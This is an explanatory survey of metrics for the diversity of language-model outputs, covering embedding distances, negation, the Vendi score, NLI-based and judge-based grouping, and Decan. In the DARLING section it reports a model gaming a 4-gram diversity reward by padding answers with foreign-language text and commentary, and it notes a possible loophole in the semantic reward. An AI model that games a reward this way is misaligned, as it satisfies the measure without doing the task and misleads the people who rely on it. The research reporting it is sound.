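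Unequal sample sizes were a problem in Yao's experiment, which compared ways of getting varied opinions from seven chat models. A language model split each response into separate opinions, and Yao measured the distances between them. Models with no assigned identity gave an average of 338 opinions per question, while models that answered as people with detailed biographies gave 204. Counting opinion clusters favours the larger set. Llama's count rose by only about 5% with biographies, from 75 to 79. When Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, biographies produced gains of 13% to 61% across the seven models.

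That comparison used rarefaction, a method from ecology. For each comparison, Yao drew 30 random samples from every set, each the size of the smallest set, and averaged their scores. The same procedure would work for graph entropy or Chamfer distance, so Su and colleagues' advice can be applied to sets of unequal size, though this takes more computation and bases each score on smaller samples. If all the sets have the same size, as when every model answers each prompt sixteen times, sample size is not a reason to prefer mean pairwise distance.

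Another reason researchers still use mean pairwise distance is that it is familiar. The *emb-diversity* tool, from the research group behind EmbDivBench, still includes it as one of three default measures because it is so common in earlier work.

### The embedding decides what counts as different

These formulas can only use differences that the embedding records. The *emb-diversity* paper shows this by computing the same measure with two embeddings for 826 essays by people and 826 by language models on the same questions. One embedding was trained to place texts with similar meanings together, and the other to recognise writing style whatever the content.

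| Mean pairwise distance | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic embedding | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style embedding | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two sets are almost equally diverse on the semantic embedding, but on the style embedding the human essays are about four times as far apart as those in the other set. The two embeddings use different scales, so the figures can be compared only within a row and do not show whether the human essays vary more in meaning than in style.

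The two sets nearly tie in the first row, but both cover the same many questions, so much of the semantic distance probably comes from the questions rather than the writers. The score is also computed across prompts, so it doesn't show whether several models would answer a single question in the same way. The questions don't explain the style result as easily, because the style embedding is meant to ignore content. Graph entropy on the style embedding, by contrast, differs by only about 1% between the human essays (5,369) and the model essays (5,320).

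Two embedding models designed to capture meaning can also give different results. Yao repeated the opinion experiment with two more embedding models and compared how they ranked the experimental conditions. Averaged over 100 questions, the rankings correlated with the original at 0.88 to 0.96, and conditions swapped places only if their scores differed by less than 0.02. For individual questions, the correlation was only 0.67 to 0.78. Changing the embedding model can therefore alter many comparisons on individual questions without changing the conclusion about the whole benchmark.

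### Why a sentence can lie close to its negation

An ordinary embedding may place street answers A and C, which differ only by the word "not", very close together, as the word counts did.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the way embedding models learn the meaning of words from the contexts in which they appear. This works well for topics but less well for negation, because a claim and its denial appear in much the same contexts. The same is true of antonyms such as "hot" and "cold".

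The table gives the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and three other sentences. The semantic scores in the essay comparison come from MPNet, and the last column is for a version that Truong and colleagues retrained.

| What the other sentence claims | MPNet | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for global warming is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
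| Global warming is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet places the contradiction closer to the original statement than it places the strong agreement. A set containing both sides of the argument could therefore have a lower mean pairwise distance than a set of paraphrases from one side.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found the same pattern in newer models. One test compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

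Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. Even for the most similar pairs, those rated above 0.8, they placed the partner closer in only 77% of cases. Cao points out that the rating scale defines similarity mainly by shared topic and detail and does not mention negation. A model can therefore match such ratings well while nearly ignoring the word "not".

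Retraining helps embedding models separate opposing claims, but may make them worse at grouping texts by topic. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to place each original near the hedged versions and far from the negated ones. On a search test built around negation, where guessing gives 25%, the score rose from 8% to 41%. On general tests, the average fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score for clustering texts fell from 43.7 to 36.9. That loss matters for diversity measurement because measures such as cluster inertia depend on related texts being close together. Better handling of "not" also does not guarantee that a model separates political positions or social roles.

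Cao's alternative leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the vector entries that best separate negations from paraphrases. Cao applies the weights only to tasks where negation matters and uses the original vectors for the rest. This suggests measuring diversity with two scores from the same vectors, a weighted one for opposing claims and an unweighted one for topics.

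## The Vendi score and other effective-number measures

A mean pairwise distance of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself. Ecologists avoid this problem by expressing diversity as an effective number of equally common, completely different kinds. Doubling the number of equally common kinds then doubles the score, whereas mean pairwise distance barely changes once there are many kinds. The Vendi score applies this idea to the similarities between texts.

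### Effective numbers in ecology

Suppose species $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the trees in a forest. Ecologists compute the Shannon entropy of the shares and take its exponential:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

With $S$ equally common species, the entropy is $\ln S$, so $D$ equals $S$. If every tree belongs to one species, $D$ is 1. Twelve answers about closing a street have an effective number of 2 if they split evenly between two views, and 1.33 if eleven express one view and one expresses the other.

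This formula treats any two species as wholly different, so two kinds of oak count as much as an oak and a pine. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a correction. For each species, they calculate its average similarity to a tree picked at random from the whole forest, including trees of its own species. This average replaces the share inside the logarithm:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln \sum_j s_{ij}\,p_j\right),$$

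where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between species $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. If no two species resemble each other, the inner sum is just $p_i$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For two equally common species with similarity $s$, it gives $2/(1+s)$.

### How the Vendi score works

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine the similarities in a different way:

1. Choose a similarity function, or kernel, that gives 1 when it compares a text with itself. For text, this is usually the cosine similarity of embeddings.
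2. Put the similarities between all $n$ texts into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal.
3. Divide $K$ by $n$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The kernel must be positive semidefinite, so none of the eigenvalues of $K/n$ can be negative. They also add up to 1, because the diagonal entries of $K/n$ do, so they can replace the species shares. If the texts form groups of identical copies with no similarity between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the groups' shares. Physicists call the entropy of such a matrix the von Neumann entropy, which gave the score its name.

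For two texts with similarity $s$, the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & s/2 \\ s/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For two texts with similarity $s$, the similarity matrix divided by 2 has eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. At $s = 0.5$ the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75 effective texts. At $s = 0.9$ they are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 1.22.

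The table compares the two formulas on these pairs and on some larger sets.

| Set | Leinster–Cobbold | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts, similarity 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Two texts, similarity 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Four answers, view and reason linked | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Four answers, view and reason independent | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Four exact copies and an outlier | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Four near-duplicates and an outlier | 1.76 | 2.18 |

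The middle rows illustrate Friedman and Dieng's main reason for using eigenvalues. Suppose each answer is for or against closing the street and gives either safety or trade as its reason. Two answers have similarity 1 if they share both view and reason, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In the linked set, two answers favour closure for safety and two oppose it for trade. The independent set contains all four combinations. The average similarity is the same in both sets, so mean pairwise distance and the Leinster–Cobbold formula give the same values for both. The Vendi score is higher for the independent set because it accounts for correlations between features.

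The last two rows show a drawback of the Vendi score. The outlier has no similarity to the other four texts, which are near-duplicates with similarity 0.9 to one another. A reader would probably count two ideas in this set, one much more common than the other, but the Vendi score exceeds 2 because the small differences among the four near-duplicates add up.

The score for texts pooled from several prompts is the number of prompts times the geometric mean of the prompts' separate scores, if each prompt has the same number of answers and answers to different prompts have no similarity. Two prompts that score 2 and 8 separately would score $2 \times \sqrt{16} = 8$ together. A pooled score can therefore be high even when one prompt's answers are very repetitive.

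### Rare items and the order of the score

The ordinary Vendi score belongs to a family with an adjustable order $q$, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduced:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The order $q$ of the Vendi score determines how much small eigenvalues count. As $q$ approaches 1, the score becomes the ordinary Vendi score. As $q$ grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

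| Order | Four exact copies and an outlier | Four near-duplicates and an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.70 |
| Infinite | 1.25 | 1.35 |

When a sample contains exact copies, a low-order score counts a rare answer almost as much as a common one, while a high-order score depends mostly on the repeated text. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* therefore recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorised training data.

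The second column is a reason to be cautious about using low orders for text. At order 0.1, the score is close to 5, as if every near-duplicate were a separate idea. Language models often produce answers that differ only slightly, and a low order magnifies these small differences as well as any real outliers.

The order-2 Vendi score is known as Rényi kernel entropy (RKE). It can be computed without eigenvalues because it equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each text paired with itself. For two texts this is $2/(1+s^2)$, or 1.60 at $s = 0.5$ and 1.10 at $s = 0.9$. Some papers use the name for the logarithm of this number, so a set of identical texts scores 0 instead of 1.

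The choice of order can matter far more than these examples suggest. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports a Vendi score of 886 and an RKE of 33 for images from BigGAN, an image generator. Both are effective numbers, so a description such as "as diverse as 33 wholly different images" is incomplete without the order.

Metric-space magnitude, which Limbeck and colleagues use, is another effective number. It turns each distance $d$ into a similarity $e^{-td}$, where $t$ sets the scale, and sums the entries of the similarity matrix's inverse. For two texts it equals $2/(1+e^{-td})$, so it rises from 1 towards 2 as $t$ increases. Plotting magnitude against $t$ shows how many texts appear distinct at each level of detail. Magnitude follows Limbeck and colleagues' rule that adding duplicates should not change diversity, so unlike the Vendi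 score it ignores how often each text is repeated.

### Where the scores move the wrong way

Mironov and Prokhorenkova tested these measures against their three requirements, which concern growing distances, duplicates and jumps. In each example below, a change that should raise diversity lowers the score, or the reverse. The points lie on a circle, and the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between them.

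| Measure | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | One of three points moves away from the other two | 1.941 | 1.916 |
| RKE (logarithm) | One of three points becomes a duplicate of its neighbour | 0.564 | 0.584 |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | Two of three items become more similar | 0.278 | 0.312 |

The Leinster–Cobbold formula also fails the duplicate test at several orders. Another method scores a set by the length of the shortest round trip through all its items, so it gives four points at 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a line the same score as four points evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A third method, based on the energy of charged particles, gives minus infinity to any set that contains a duplicate, so it can't compare two such sets.

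The Vendi score fails because some similarities are negative. The first and third points start more than a right angle apart, so their cosine is negative, and a cosine of −1 gives the same eigenvalues as a cosine of 1. Two texts with exactly opposite vectors therefore have a Vendi score of 1, as if they were copies. On the clock face from the previous section, the score is 1 with six texts at 12 and six at 6, and 2 with one text at every hour. Text embeddings rarely point in nearly opposite directions, so this problem should seldom be severe.

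The duplicate problem can occur when every similarity is positive. In the RKE example, the middle point starts near the third point but also has some similarity to the first. Moving it onto the third point removes almost all of that similarity, which raises the score more than the duplicate lowers it. The ordinary Vendi score also wrongly rises, from 1.86 to 1.89. But mean pairwise distance rises much more, from 0.52 to 0.62, so the Vendi score gives a developer less incentive to replace intermediate answers with extreme ones.

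### Dependence on the kernel and the encoder

A Vendi score is meaningful only relative to its kernel. In *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025), three simulated agents learned eight ways of moving around a square. Their reward was the Vendi score, which was computed with a different kernel for each agent. One kernel produced movements in different directions, another pushed the movements away from one another, and a third made them differ in how widely they spread.

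For text, the encoder (the embedding model) also changes the scale of the scores. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several copies of a model criticise and revise one another's answers, in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*. They used six methods to generate sets of five scientific ideas per prompt and scored the sets with five encoders. The table shows three of the methods.

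| Encoder | Single model | Standard debate | Creative-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
| Jina | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3 | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BGE | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| Gemma | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.36 |

Nguyen and colleagues' method, Creative-MAD, is designed to keep the agents' answers different from one another. Its Vendi score with the BGE encoder is 1.86, well below the 2.47 that standard debate gets with MiniLM. Five texts would score 2.54 if every pair had similarity 0.675, and 1.66 if every pair had similarity 0.86. An encoder that gives every pair a higher similarity therefore produces lower scores, even if the same texts are most alike under both encoders, so scores from papers that use different encoders are not comparable.

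The rankings are more stable. The other four encoders ranked the six methods much as MiniLM did, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, and Creative-MAD came first every time. However, with Qwen3, standard debate scored slightly above the single model, contrary to the study's central claim that standard debate reduces diversity. The test also used only one benchmark and one model to write the ideas.

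Creative-MAD also has an advantage in this comparison because it selects for something close to what the Vendi score measures. It uses embedding distances to show each agent the answers least like its own. Creative-MAD leads under five encoders, so the result is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one, but the encoders may share weaknesses. For example, if they all place a claim close to its negation, the Vendi score will miss that disagreement whichever encoder is used.

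Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which turns the distance $d$ between two embeddings into the similarity $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. The user has to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very small, any two texts that differ at all count as completely different, and the score approaches the number of distinct texts. If it is very large, all texts count as the same, and the score approaches 1.

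### Sample size and computing cost

A set of five texts can have a Vendi score of at most 5, however varied the model's answers would be over thousands of attempts. Farnia and colleagues prove more generally that, for independent samples from the same source, the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. A small sample misses some kinds of output that a larger one would contain, so its score underestimates the diversity of the source.

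The size of this bias is easy to work out for RKE. Suppose a model has ten equally likely, wholly unrelated answers to a question, so its true effective number is 10. Two separate answers match with probability 1/10, but the formula also compares each of the $n$ answers with itself, where the similarity is always 1. The expected average of the squared similarities is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{10}.$$

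Dividing 1 by this gives about 3.6 for five answers, 6.4 for sixteen and 9.2 for a hundred. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias from the average, but it doesn't work well on a single small set. In 30% of samples of five, all the answers would differ, so the average would be zero and the corrected score infinite.

Farnia and colleagues measured how the ordinary Vendi score grows with sample size on three collections of photographs, and found that it was still climbing substantially at 20,000 images. They did not test text, so it remains unclear how many answers a model must give before its score levels off. Until someone measures this, it is safest to compare sets of the same size, using rarefaction if necessary. Generated images still scored below real photographs when the sample sizes were equal, so a difference in sample size does not explain that gap.

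The limit of 20,000 comes from computing cost. Finding the eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, so twice as many texts take eight times as long. There are three main ways to reduce the cost:

- With cosine similarity, a smaller matrix built from the embeddings has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For embeddings with $d$ entries it is only $d \times d$, and the time grows in proportion to $n$. The result is exact.
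- The Nyström method estimates the eigenvalues from a sample of the matrix's columns. It also works when there are no embeddings.
- RKE avoids eigenvalues altogether, but it gives less weight to rare items.

The $d \times d$ matrix in the first shortcut has at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues. With cosine similarity and MiniLM's 384-dimensional embeddings, the Vendi score therefore can't exceed 384, even for a dataset with thousands of unrelated topics. The Gaussian kernel doesn't have this limit, but the exact shortcut doesn't work with it.

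### Agreement with human judgement

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the Vendi score matches what readers notice. In the study, groups of model agents wrote research proposals on 20 topics under five forms of collaboration, such as a group of junior researchers or a team with a leader. Five PhD students in AI then each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which system had written each set, and chose the set in each pair with the more diverse research ideas.

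The Vendi score agreed with the majority of the raters in 87% of comparisons, mean pairwise distance in 81%, and a measure of how far the proposals lie from their average embedding in 82%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so all three detect something that experts recognise as diversity. The Vendi score's advantage is less certain, since a gap of five or six percentage points could be due partly to which pairs the raters happened to see.

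The task also favoured embedding measures. Chen and colleagues used the same four parts (title, motivation, hypothesis and method) for every proposal to reduce differences in style and layout. The result may not hold for stories, where style is part of the variation, or for opposing opinions on one question.

Chen and colleagues also recomputed the scores with a second encoder and state that the order of the five forms of collaboration was identical, but their figures show that two forms swapped places. With the first encoder, groups with a mix of senior and junior researchers scored 6.08 and groups with no assigned roles scored 5.57. With the second, the scores were almost equal, at 4.13 and 4.14. The top two forms and the bottom one kept their ranks.

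A larger difficulty is that the Vendi scores do not clearly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that authority suppresses diversity. They describe the groups with a leader as collapsing towards agreement, yet those groups had the second-highest score of the five, 6.93, behind only the junior groups at 8.08. The claim of collapse rests on a different analysis, of how close each proposal lies to the centre of its group. The 87% is an overall figure, so it does not show whether the raters saw the proposals from groups with a leader as diverse.

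The study also divides the Vendi score by the number of agents, and this ratio falls from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The ratio falls mainly because the number of agents grows. The Vendi score, which covers 50 proposals per topic regardless of how many agents wrote them, rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The ratio can't be the share of agents who contribute a distinct idea, because it is above 1 with three agents.

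The debate study by Nguyen and colleagues reports a similar figure, 88% agreement with human judgement, but it is much weaker evidence. Two annotators each judged 20 prompts, choosing the more diverse of two sets, one from Creative-MAD and one from standard debate. They chose Creative-MAD for 35 of the 40 prompts, and the Vendi score was higher for Creative-MAD on 38. Always choosing Creative-MAD would also have matched the annotators on 35 prompts, or 88%. The totals imply that the Vendi score matched the annotators on only one of the five prompts where they found standard debate more diverse.

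Both studies tested only which of two sets people consider more diverse. Nguyen and colleagues considered asking annotators to sort the outputs into distinct approaches but decided it would take too long. Counting these approaches would be the natural test of an effective number, because it could show whether readers find about eight distinct ideas in a set with a Vendi score of 8.

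## Using a second model to judge whether outputs differ

Researchers can give the texts to a second model and have it judge whether they differ, instead of measuring distances between embeddings, which may place a claim close to its denial.

### NLI diversity

A natural language inference (NLI) model reads two sentences and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the first implies the second, contradiction if they can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used these labels to score a chatbot's replies to one conversation:

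1. Run the NLI model on every pair of replies, in both directions.
2. Count each contradiction as +1, each neutral label as 0 and each entailment as −1.
3. Add up the results.

If the NLI model labels the street answers correctly, A and B entail each other and score −2, while A and C contradict each other and score +2. The pair that disagrees therefore ranks above the pair that agrees, the reverse of their order under distinct-n. Because the score is a sum, its range grows with the number of replies. Five replies need 20 comparisons, so their score can range from −20 to +20.

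Stasaski and Hearst also tried two variants. One counts neutral labels as +1, like contradictions. The other weights each contradiction or entailment by the probability that the NLI model gives it, so a contradiction with probability 0.9 adds 0.9.

They tested all three on two datasets that Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant built for comparing diversity metrics. In the first, crowdworkers wrote sets of five replies with either similar or different content, and varied the wording in both cases. In the second, a language model wrote sets of ten replies at different temperatures. The table shows how well each score correlates with the intended level of diversity.

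| Score | Content varied | Temperature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Embedding distance | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| NLI diversity | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Neutral variant | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Confidence variant | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Human raters | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The confidence variant almost matches the human raters on content, although its confidence interval overlaps the embedding score's. Distinct-n is much better at detecting a change in temperature, which alters wording as well as content.

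Stasaski and Hearst conclude that contradictions are a better sign of diversity than neutral labels. But on the first dataset, the number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65 with people's diversity ratings, about as strong as the confidence variant's 0.64, while the number of contradictions had a correlation of only 0.46. Much of the metric's success may therefore come from detecting repetition. The metric also adds little to the score for differences that aren't disagreements. Two answers that support closing the street, one for cleaner air and one for less noise, would usually be labeled neutral and add nothing.

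An NLI model can also label incoherent replies as contradictions. Stasaski and Hearst used their metric to replace replies until more than 10 of the 20 labels were contradictions. In one example, a caller has left a message about opera tickets. The procedure replaced a reply about the ticket's availability with one beginning "No, I m not going to be your wife", and the score rose from 4 to 10. On average, automatic measures of relevance barely changed, but nobody rated the new replies by hand. Anyone who selects outputs by NLI diversity needs to check separately that the outputs make sense.

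The metric also works only within a prompt, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A second model can also sort answers into groups with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known score of this kind, semantic entropy, to estimate how uncertain a model is about a factual question. It has three steps:

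1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The NLI model sees the question too, so that "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the street question. Six favour closing the street, three oppose it, and one favours closing it only at weekends. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

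$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90.$$

Its exponential gives an effective number of 2.45. Simply counting the groups gives 3, a measure of variety alone.

Kuhn and colleagues' own version weights each answer by the probability the language model assigns to it. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so many researchers use the share of answers in each group, as in the street example. Researchers call this version discrete semantic entropy or, as in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), cluster-assignment entropy.

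Ten answers are a common sample size, but they may miss some of the meanings a model can produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the discrete version with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers, and found that small samples gave values that were too low on average. Their correction starts from an estimate that ecologists use for unseen species. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups and $f_1$ of those groups contain only one answer, the estimated number of meanings is

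$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

For the street answers this is 30/9, or 3.3. The formula fails when every answer is in its own group, so McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on graded entailment scores in that case. With ten answers, their corrected entropy was closer to the 100-answer figure for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers, the correction more than halved the mean squared error.

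### How one wrong decision changes the groups

The effect of a wrong pairwise decision depends on how the method builds groups. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. This saves time but assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third.

A model's decisions may not follow that rule. *Intent Factored Generation* uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare texts, to check every pair of answers. It then puts any answers connected by a chain of matches into one group. The table shows how a single error can change the grouping of the ten street answers.

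| Decisions | Group sizes | Groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.45 |
| One missed match, one-member comparison | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.22 |
| One false match, one-member comparison | 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.23 |
| One false match, chains | 9, 1 | 2 | 1.38 |

When matches are chained, a group of three or more stays together even if the judge misses one match within it. But one false match between a supporter and an opponent of closure merges their groups. Of the 45 pairs in the example, 27 belong to different groups. If a judge wrongly matched 5% of such pairs, and its errors were independent, 75% of sets like this would contain at least one false match.

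Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against 300 hand-labelled examples and found 92.7% accuracy on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. Two-way entailment works well for short factual answers but is a much stricter test for longer ones, because any extra detail can put an answer in a new group. For example, "Close the street to protect children" implies "Close the street" but not the reverse, so the two answers go in separate groups. A set of essays could end up with as many groups as texts.

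Kernel language entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* also describes, avoids all-or-nothing decisions by using the NLI model's graded scores as weights in a network of answers. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, as the Vendi score does with similarities.

### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

People can also define equivalence by example. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of how varied a model's answers are, uses a classifier trained on annotators' judgments of whether pairs of answers to 1,100 prompts were equivalent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same annotations to train a classifier that reads up to 8,192 tokens instead of 512. The new classifier agreed with people on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, compared with 79% for the original. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o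 and o1-mini, did worse when prompted to make the same decision.

A second model with 78% accuracy would get about 6 of the 28 comparisons among eight answers wrong. This error rate may be good enough for an average over thousands of prompts, but the groups for any single prompt could be badly wrong.

An LLM judge needs no training data, and the user can change what counts as "the same" by rewriting the prompt. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses one because "The early Polish state" and "Poland" can be the same answer to a question even though they share no words. A judge's score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so papers need to report both.

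A judge's decisions also need checking against people's, and the natural standard is how often people agree with one another. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports that the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. People agreed less about diversity than about quality. On diversity, the judge matched the combined human verdict slightly more often than individual people matched each other, which the paper attributes to averaging, since combining verdicts reduces the effect of one person's quirks.

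The choice of statistic can make the same judge look better or worse. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five responses by how the responses grouped by meaning. The judge matched the expert score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. The paper describes the judge as a robust substitute for human grouping, although about a third of its scores differed from the experts'. Accuracy can also mislead when most pairs differ. In the street example, a judge that always answered "different" would be correct on 60% of the pairs but find no repetition. Separate rates for false matches and missed matches would reveal this failure.

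A second judge can show whether the results depend on one model. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a small Qwen3 model with one about 60 times larger and found that their accuracy as judges differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller model more often rejected unusual rewordings of a correct answer. In a diversity score, this error would put equivalent outputs in separate groups and make the outputs look more varied. Two models from the same family may also share mistakes. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), where judges decided whether answers were valid, a Qwen model agreed with people on 80.9% of cases but with GPT-5.4 on only 73.4%.

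Judges can also favour a text because of its position or length, so it is worth running each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Some instructions make order matter even for a perfect judge. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues prompt GPT-4o and o1-mini to judge whether the second response adds substantial information to the first. If one response is a summary of the other, the answer is no when the summary comes second but may be yes when it comes first.

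### A semantic reward against a 4-gram reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues built their classifier for a training method called DARLING, which rewards a language model for answers that are both good and different. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and the classifier sorts them into groups. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, and its reward is

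$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} \times \text{diversity}.$$

To test whether the classifier was necessary, they replaced the diversity term with the share of an answer's 4-grams that appear in none of the other answers. They compared both versions with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only quality. For open-ended tasks, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats.

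| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing win rate | Distinct answers | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality × 4-grams | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × classifier | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

The win rates come from an LLM judge that compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, and the number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench. Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while the share of distinct 4-grams fell by only about one percentage point. Both diversity rewards gave similar quality, but the classifier reward preserved far more distinct answers and even produced slightly more distinct 4-grams than the 4-gram reward.

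The comparison of distinct answers gives DARLING an advantage, because NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the classifier in DARLING's reward. A model that learned to exploit the quirks of one classifier could score well on the other.

Mathematics gives a more independent test because a program can check the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems, using a separate classifier to group solutions by strategy. They measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@128, the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems.

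| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × 4-grams | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The classifier improved both figures. The 4-gram reward made single attempts slightly worse and raised pass@128 by one point, a small difference given that three of the four sets contain only 30 problems each.

The model often exploited the 4-gram reward by adding text in another language or comments on how hard the problem was. After one geometry answer, it wrote sections on the tough parts, what it had learned and similar problems. These additions contained new 4-grams, so they raised the reward without changing the solution.

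The semantic reward may also have a loophole. One test prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation necessary. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers, but gave a long explanation each time. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two answers that recommend the same shop as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user who wanted only the name would probably consider them the same.

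### Decan

The methods above need a model that can recognise whether two texts are equivalent. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, instead measure how well a base model can predict each text after reading the others. If the texts repeat one another, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. Their measure, Decan, works as follows:

1. Give the base model the prompt and all $n$ texts in a row. For each token of the last text, take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Add these up and divide by the text's length in bytes. The average over many random orders is $a_n$, in bits per byte.
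2. Do the same for each text with only the prompt before it, and call the average $\bar{h}$. The coherence is $C = 2^{-\bar{h}}$.
3. Multiply the two:

$$D = C \times a_n.$$

The coherence term penalises noise. Random characters stay unpredictable however many examples the model is given, so $a_n$ is high. But the model also assigns each text a very low probability, so $C$ is close to 0.

Decan needs no embedding model, reference texts, human labels or specially trained classifier. It also evaluates all the texts together, so it can detect a pattern across the whole set. Evaluating ten texts in 50 random orders takes 60 runs of the base model, one for each order and one for each text alone.

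Khoriaty and colleagues first tried it on artificial sets of ten texts, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model.

| Set | $C$ | $a_n$ | Decan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
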